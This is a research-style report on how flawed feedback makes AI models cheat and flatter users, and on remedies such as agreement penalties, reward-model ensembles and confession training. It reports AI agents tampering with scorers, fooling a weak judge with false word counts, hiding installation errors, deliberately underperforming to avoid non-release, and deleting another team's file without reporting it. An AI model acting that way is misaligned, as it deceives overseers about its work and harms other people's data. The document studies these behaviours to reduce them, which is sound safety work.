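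The broadest recent comparison comes from Gray Swan, an AI security company that launched a public record of its safety tests in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, with results for 20 models averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a forbidden boundary. One agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

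Cheating rates vary widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. InternetUA reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two newer Google models cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, so the developer is a poor guide to how much a particular model cheats.

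These figures measure cheating in general, and only some of the cheats would mislead anyone. It is also unclear from them whether flawed feedback caused the cheating. Gemini 3.8 Flash may have learned to cheat from exploitable checks in training, had less safety training than the others, or misunderstood the limits of its tasks. CyberScoop reports that AISI's researchers suspect training methods, because more capable models were no more likely to cheat in AISI's own tests, but training methods include much besides feedback.

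Low rates are also hard to interpret. In a small test by Golechha and colleagues, telling a model that it was being evaluated reduced its misbehaviour more than telling it to act ethically did. A model that recognised Gray Swan's scenarios as tests might also behave better in them than in real use. To find out how much feedback contributes, a developer would have to train copies of one model that differed only in the quality of their feedback, then compare how often they cheat and what they say about it afterwards.

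## Which remedies work, and how well?

The most dependable remedy for flawed feedback is to give the judge the missing information. In the reading experiment, accuracy rose well above chance when Chandna and colleagues gave the policy and the reward model the full text of the story. Most feedback is harder to repair, because nobody can tell a rater in advance whether a piece of advice will turn out well, and some raters prefer agreement even when they have all the facts. In those cases, developers can adjust the reward, train the model to resist pressure, or reward it separately for reporting its own faults.

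### Improving the judgements

Extra time helps only if raters can use it to work out whether an answer is correct. The programmers in the study by Wen and colleagues used nearly all of their ten minutes per program but approved almost half of the trained model's incorrect programs. A thorough set of tests would probably have helped them more than another ten minutes.

Some answers are easier to judge once their consequences are visible. Asking for ratings at that point, known as hindsight feedback, makes it riskier for a model to hide a failure, but most hidden failures have to come to light before honesty pays. Take the agent that suppressed the error messages from a failed CUDA installation. The rater gave a silent log −2 points and a visible error −4, so hiding the failure paid. Once discovered, a hidden failure is worth −5. If a share q of hidden failures comes to light before the rating,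 the average rating for hiding one is

−5q − 2(1 − q),

which is lower than −4 only when q is above two thirds. The real threshold may be higher. A rater who knows that most failures come to light will reasonably grow less suspicious of silent logs, and that makes the remaining hidden failures more rewarding. Allowing for this raises the threshold to 80%.

Outcomes also depend on luck, so ratings made after the outcome is known contain more noise. A developer could avoid waiting by having a model simulate the consequences, but raters would then repeat the simulator's mistakes. When nobody can show raters what they missed, a developer could instead model what they saw, though this leaves the true goal ambiguous in some cases.

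If raters reward agreement because they share the user's mistake, having strangers judge the answers should help. For example, people who hold a misconception might choose the agreeing response 80% of the time, and people who don't might choose it 40% of the time. Agreement would then win 80% of comparisons when the raters are the users who wrote the prompts and hold the misconception, but only 48% when the raters are strangers and one in five of them holds it. This conjecture from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* still needs to be tested. Strangers would help less if most people share the misconception, or if raters simply like answers that are kind to the user.

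An AI critic can help raters by pointing out possible faults, since checking one alleged fault is easier than searching for all of them, but false alarms can cancel the benefit. Suppose raters pass 80% of correct programs and 48% of faulty ones, a difference of 32 percentage points. A critic then finds the fault in half of the faulty programs, so only 24% of them pass. If it also invents faults in 30% of the correct programs and raters believe it every time, the share of correct programs that pass falls to 56%. The difference is still 32 points, so by this measure the feedback is no more informative than before. If raters reject half of the false alarms, the difference rises to 44 points. Rewarding a critic for persuading raters would also reward it for convincing false alarms, so it would be safer to reward it only for faults that a test confirms.

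### A penalty for agreeing

Corrected training losses can compensate for random slips, but a consistent preference for agreement needs a correction aimed at agreement itself. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest one that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. On prompts where the user holds a false belief, the developer replaces the reward with

corrected reward = reward − λA,

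where A is 1 if the response agrees with the user and 0 if it does not. The penalty is

λ = (1/k) × log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative.

Here k is the optimisation pressure, m₁ is the average of exp(k × reward) over the starting model's agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections.

In the earlier example where every agreeing response scored 0.41 points more than every correction, the necessary penalty, λ, is 0.41 at any pressure. This cancels the lead, so the model still agrees 30% of the time. In other cases, λ depends on the pressure. In the example where a few unusually persuasive agreeing responses scored 3, the other agreeing responses scored 0, and corrections scored 1, no penalty is necessary at a pressure of 1 because training already reduces agreement. At a pressure of 3, λ is 0.47.

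Shapira and colleagues prove that this policy stays closer to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, as measured by KL divergence, than any other policy that is no more sycophantic than the starting model. The penalty lowers the reward for every agreeing response by the same amount, so if RLHF would have made one agreeing response twice as common as another, it remains twice as common. The relative frequencies of corrections also stay the same. Only the split between agreeing responses and corrections changes, and only as much as the limit on sycophancy requires. Any other policy within that limit would change the relative frequencies within a group or reduce agreement more than necessary, and either change would increase the divergence.

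But because the penalty leaves each group as it is, it doesn't stop training from favouring the more persuasive agreeing responses. In the example with a few persuasive responses, training at a pressure of 3 raises their share of the agreeing responses from 1% to 99%, with or without the penalty. The penalised model agrees with false beliefs as often as it did at the start, but far more convincingly.

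The penalty also returns the model only to its starting level, which may already be too high. If so, a developer can choose a larger penalty. In the first example, at a pressure of 5, a penalty of 0.68 would reduce agreement with false beliefs from 30% to 10%.

Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman had already tried a simpler penalty. According to *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), they trained a linear probe to detect sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity, then built its output into the reward. Using this new reward to pick the best of N responses measurably reduced sycophancy in several open models. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), a notice from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Freedman was a doctoral student, presents this as a general method for behaviour that RLHF does not discourage enough. Shapira and colleagues cite Papadatos and Freedman's result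 in support of their own penalty, but they have not tested it in training, and it is still unclear how much of RLHF's benefit such a penalty preserves.

### What the detector misses

A penalty on agreement works only as well as the detector that decides which responses agree. An answer can endorse a belief by choosing which facts to mention, without saying the user is right. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that any practical detector will be noisy, and that a policy trained against it may learn to exploit its errors.

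Even a small gap in what the detector catches can undo the penalty. If the starting model agrees with a false belief in 30% of its responses and the detector misses the subtlest tenth of those, undetected agreement starts at 3% of all responses. At a pressure of 5 with the penalty of 0.68, detected agreement falls from 27% of responses to 7%, while undetected agreement grows from 3% to 23%. The developer would see a large improvement, but the model would still agree with the false belief about 30% of the time.

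Best-of-N selection is an easier test of a detector than training, because the model does not change and so cannot learn new ways of agreeing. The probe's success in selection is therefore limited evidence of how it would perform as a training penalty.

The detector must also distinguish harmful agreement from helpful agreement. Fein and colleagues had trouble with this when they tried to remove agreement from reward models.

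### Fixing one bias can worsen another

Reward models' dislike of hedged answers is easier to correct. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. They then found and removed the direction in each model's internal activity that separated hedged answers from direct ones. The result was roughly what one would want, with each model preferring direct answers on questions it ranked correctly and hedged answers on questions it got wrong.

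The right strength of removal varied between reward models. In a related test, the researchers measured how closely a reward model's preference for stated confidence correlated with whether the answer was right. Fully removing the model's preferences about confidence raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Removing them at half strength left the second model's correlation unchanged.

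Efforts to stop reward models from favouring long answers have also gone too far. Several recent reward models, trained on data curated to remove that preference, penalise length so much that they sometimes score a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

A correction can work as intended on its target and still make the model worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty for each token it wrote. The table compares training without the penalty to training with the largest penalty they tried.

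| Result | No length penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model stated | 80% | 84% |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty must have caused the damage.

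Such side effects arise because features of a response tend to go together. If the features of the starting model's responses follow a bell curve and the reward is a weighted sum of them, then reducing the reward's weight on length by w changes average confidence by

−k × w × Cov(length, confidence).

When the model's longer responses tend to be more hesitant, the covariance between length and confidence is negative, and confidence rises even though nobody changed the reward for it. This covariance is a property of the starting model, so examining the reward model alone won't reveal it.

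Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general version of this point. They construct four starting models for which the same correction to the same reward has different outcomes: it succeeds cleanly, succeeds with side effects, replaces one bias with another, or removes something useful. Every test of the reward model on a fixed set of responses gives the same result in all four cases, even if the tester knows each response's true quality. The tester can distinguish the cases only by examining the responses that the policy writes after optimisation.

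Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to rule out the three worse outcomes. Five, including Fein and Lamparth's own probe method, lowered true quality in at least one setting, though the probe method still helped with four of five reward models. Twelve others improved the optimised policy, but nobody had measured enough side effects to rule out a new bias. For the remaining thirteen, nobody had measured the policy's true quality. The methods may still work, but the published results are not enough to show it.

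The researchers recommend testing a corrected reward on at least two different starting models, using best-of-N selection or a short training run, and tracking correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy together. OpenAI has decided to let behaviour problems block a launch, and the same kind of testing would help it apply that policy, since it can act only on problems that someone has measured.

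A length penalty might favour siding with the user, although it had no significant effect on how often the model gave way to users in the training experiment. The reason for concern is that, in 14,375 responses to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be at fault, those that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than comparable ones that did not.

### Combining several reward models

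Developers who don't know which bias to look for can train several reward models and trust a high score only when the models agree. This works well if the models make different mistakes. In the earlier example of choosing the best of sixteen responses, a perfect reward model would have selected a response 1.77 above average, while one with bell-shaped errors selected a response 1.25 above average. Averaging the scores of four such imperfect models raises the 1.25 to 1.58 if their errors are independent, but only to 1.39 if half of each model's error variance is shared with the others.

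A more cautious rule uses the lowest score from any of the reward models. It works particularly well against rare, large errors. When the reward model that wrongly added ten points to 1% of responses chose from a hundred, the average quality of its choices was only 1.09. Using the lower score from two such models would raise this to about 2.5, because they would seldom overrate the same response. Another version subtracts more from the score when the models disagree more. Both rules can also discourage good but unusual answers, because reward models are likely to disagree on them.

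Ensembles of reward models, like panels of AI judges, don't help when every model has the same bias. If all the models learned from raters who prefer answers that agree with them, their scores will match and so look reliable. Fein and colleagues argue that ensembles make rewards more stable in general but cannot single out and remove a particular bias.

### Training a model to hold its ground

Telling a model not to be sycophantic is unreliable. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) tested this with questions followed by a hint at the answer, such as "It is probably not the case." An instruction to ignore the user's premise made little difference to most models and made others more sycophantic. It worked best on Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, but the hint still influenced them.

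Changing the user's message seems to work better. Researchers at the UK's AISI found that sycophancy depends on whether the user asks or asserts something, whose perspective the message takes, and how certain the user sounds. Based on this, *Ask don't tell* (Dubois, 2026) proposes putting a question to the model instead of an opinion, which reduced sycophancy more than asking the model not to be sycophantic. The shop owner could ask what caused the fall in sales without mentioning the price rise. But users have to know to do this, and they can't easily ask about their own theory or decision without revealing it.

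Consistency training aims to make this kind of rewording unnecessary. The developer takes the model's answer to a neutral question and trains the model to give the same answer when the prompt also contains the user's opinion. The method needs no human judgement of the answers, so it avoids raters' bias, but if the neutral answer is wrong, the model is trained to repeat the error. The training can also cause misbehaviour in areas it didn't target, according to 2026 work by Africa and Mani cited by Lamparth and colleagues.

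An older approach fine-tunes the model on made-up examples in which a claim's truth is unrelated to the user's opinion of it. *A Few Bad Neurons* reports that this substantially reduced sycophancy on new prompts. But according to *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), the fine-tuning often made models worse at other things, so researchers have looked for narrower changes. One method edits only certain attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between words. Another, in *A Few Bad Neurons*, uses a sparse autoencoder to find the features to target. The 2025 paper also cites evidence that having the model reason first can give it more opportunity to rationalise the user's view, so reasoning first is not a safe alternative.

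Recent remedies have reduced sycophancy substantially but have not eliminated it. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compared several remedies in multiple languages. The best single remedy lowered the sycophancy rate by 23 to 28 percentage points in Llama, 27 to 34 in Qwen and 16 to 18 in GPT. In weaker models, gaps in ability limited further progress more than the choice of remedy did. A model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question has little basis for choosing its own guess over the user's.

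### When a model stops listening

A model that contradicts users who are right has not improved. The penalty on agreement can easily cause this, because it should apply only when the user is wrong, and a developer often doesn't know when that is. The table continues the earlier example at a pressure of 5. It assumes that users are right four times out of five, and that the starting model agrees with 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. The last column counts agreement with true claims and correction of false ones.

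| Training | Agrees with true claims | Agrees with false claims | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90% | 30% | 86% |
| RLHF without a penalty | 99% | 76% | 84% |
| Penalty on all agreement | 70% | 10% | 74% |
| Penalty only where the user is wrong | 99% | 10% | 97% |

The indiscriminate penalty eliminates most of the sycophancy but produces the least accurate model in the table. It would still score as high as the perfectly targeted penalty on a test in which every user is mistaken.

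*Have the VLMs Lost Confidence?* (2024), a study of models that answer questions about images, guards against this with two measurements. The researchers count how often the model abandons a right answer when the user suggests a wrong one, and how often it corrects a wrong answer when the user objects. A good model should score low on the first measurement and high on the second.

The difference between how often a reward model sides with right suggestions and how often it sides with wrong ones is more informative than either rate alone. The worst model that Fein and colleagues tested sided with 63% of wrong suggestions and a newer one with 58%, so that rate alone makes them look almost equally sycophantic. But the newer model also sided with nearly all right suggestions, while the older one hardly distinguished right suggestions from wrong ones.

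Changing an answer is often reasonable even without a new argument. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model assigns one a 70% probability of being right. The user, who is right about such questions 80% of the time, independently chooses the other. The user's answer then has a 63% chance of being right, so the model should switch. A model trained to give the same answer with or without the user's opinion would be right on 70% of such questions, compared with 80% for one that always deferred to this user. The model should keep its answer only when it has better evidence than the user does.

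### Rewarding confessions

A developer who cannot remove the reward for a bad answer can still reward the model for admitting to it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which the model answers and then writes a confession for the developer. The confession lists what the answer should have done, assesses whether it did so, and notes any doubts or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps the reward for its answer and earns more by admitting that it cheated.

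Response A in the sales example would keep its high rating for claiming to cover all twelve regions. In its confession, the model would do best to report that two files had failed to open. But it would not report the mistake about February if it had simply misread the dates.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and gave it tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that the model misbehaved and did not confess was 4.4%. The wording suggests that this is a share of all answers. If so, the share of misbehaviour that went unreported is higher, at about 9% if the model misbehaved in half its answers and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth of them.

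The confession's reward model can make mistakes too, so a model might learn to fool it as well. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why they expect honesty to win anyway. It pays to confess whenever

P(judge accepts a true admission) > P(judge accepts a false denial).

On a hard programming task, a model might have a 10% chance of solving the problem and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating is more likely to succeed. A false denial of cheating might also have a 50% chance of being believed. But a model that fooled the tests can point to exactly how it did so, and the judge only has to check that claim. If true admissions convince the judge more than half the time, confessing is the better strategy.

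An experiment with a deliberately weak judge supports this argument. The model had to write sentences with specified numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words, and the judge became worse at detecting failures. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, until the model reported nearly all of its failures.

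In a follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared the model's confessions before and after an improved version of the training. Before training, when the model had misbehaved, it often said only that it was unsure whether it had failed an objective. After training, it was more likely to admit the failure. Results appeared to get worse on one test, in which the model deliberately did badly because a high score would have kept it from release. Most of these cases were borderline, because the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not explain why.

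The method depends on admissions being easier to verify than denials are to fake. This is true when a model rigs a test, because the rigging leaves evidence in the code, but it may not be true of flattering advice, where "I gave my honest view" is hard to disprove. It may also not be true if the model can predict its judge well enough to know which denials will pass. A model could also admit a trivial fault instead of a serious one. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from confusion rather than an attempt to mislead, but the judge would have the most trouble with deceptions that researchers also find hard to detect.

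Confessions reveal misbehaviour but don't prevent it. If developers deducted points from any answer whose confession admitted cheating, training would again reward the model for denying it. Barak and colleagues also note that a model may answer questions honestly but never mention a problem nobody asked about. Its ordinary written reasoning might reveal such a problem, and in many of their tests a monitor that read the reasoning did better than one that read the confession. However, those tests mostly measured whether a hint had influenced the model, which is not quite what confessions are for.

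### Comparing current models

Which current model looks most honest depends on the test. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in Gray Swan's scenarios, but it guessed far more often than Google's Gemini 4 Argon in Artificial Analysis's test. Neither test measures whether a model gives way to users, so a good result on either is weak evidence about sycophancy.

Sycophancy tests are hard to compare because the result depends on what the model knows about the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) used two weeks of real context from 38 people. Adding a stored profile of the user increased agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, and made-up context unrelated to the user increased it by 15% in Llama 4 Scout. These models are no longer current, but the finding suggests that a test with an empty conversation may underestimate sycophancy in a product that remembers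 its users. Two developers could also report the same score from tests that differ in topic, amount of pressure and what counts as giving way.

Commercial pressure may be less of an obstacle to these remedies than the experiments by Cheng and colleagues imply. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 1,500 people made choices in 30 settings with advice from a measurably sycophantic AI. On average, the advice moved people away from their initial leanings, although most experts surveyed beforehand had expected the opposite. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened this benefit, and participants did not prefer the more sycophantic version. Cheng and colleagues had tested a much starker contrast, between an AI that supported people in a personal conflict and one that criticised them. A company that made its assistant somewhat less agreeable, without making it harsh, might not lose many users.
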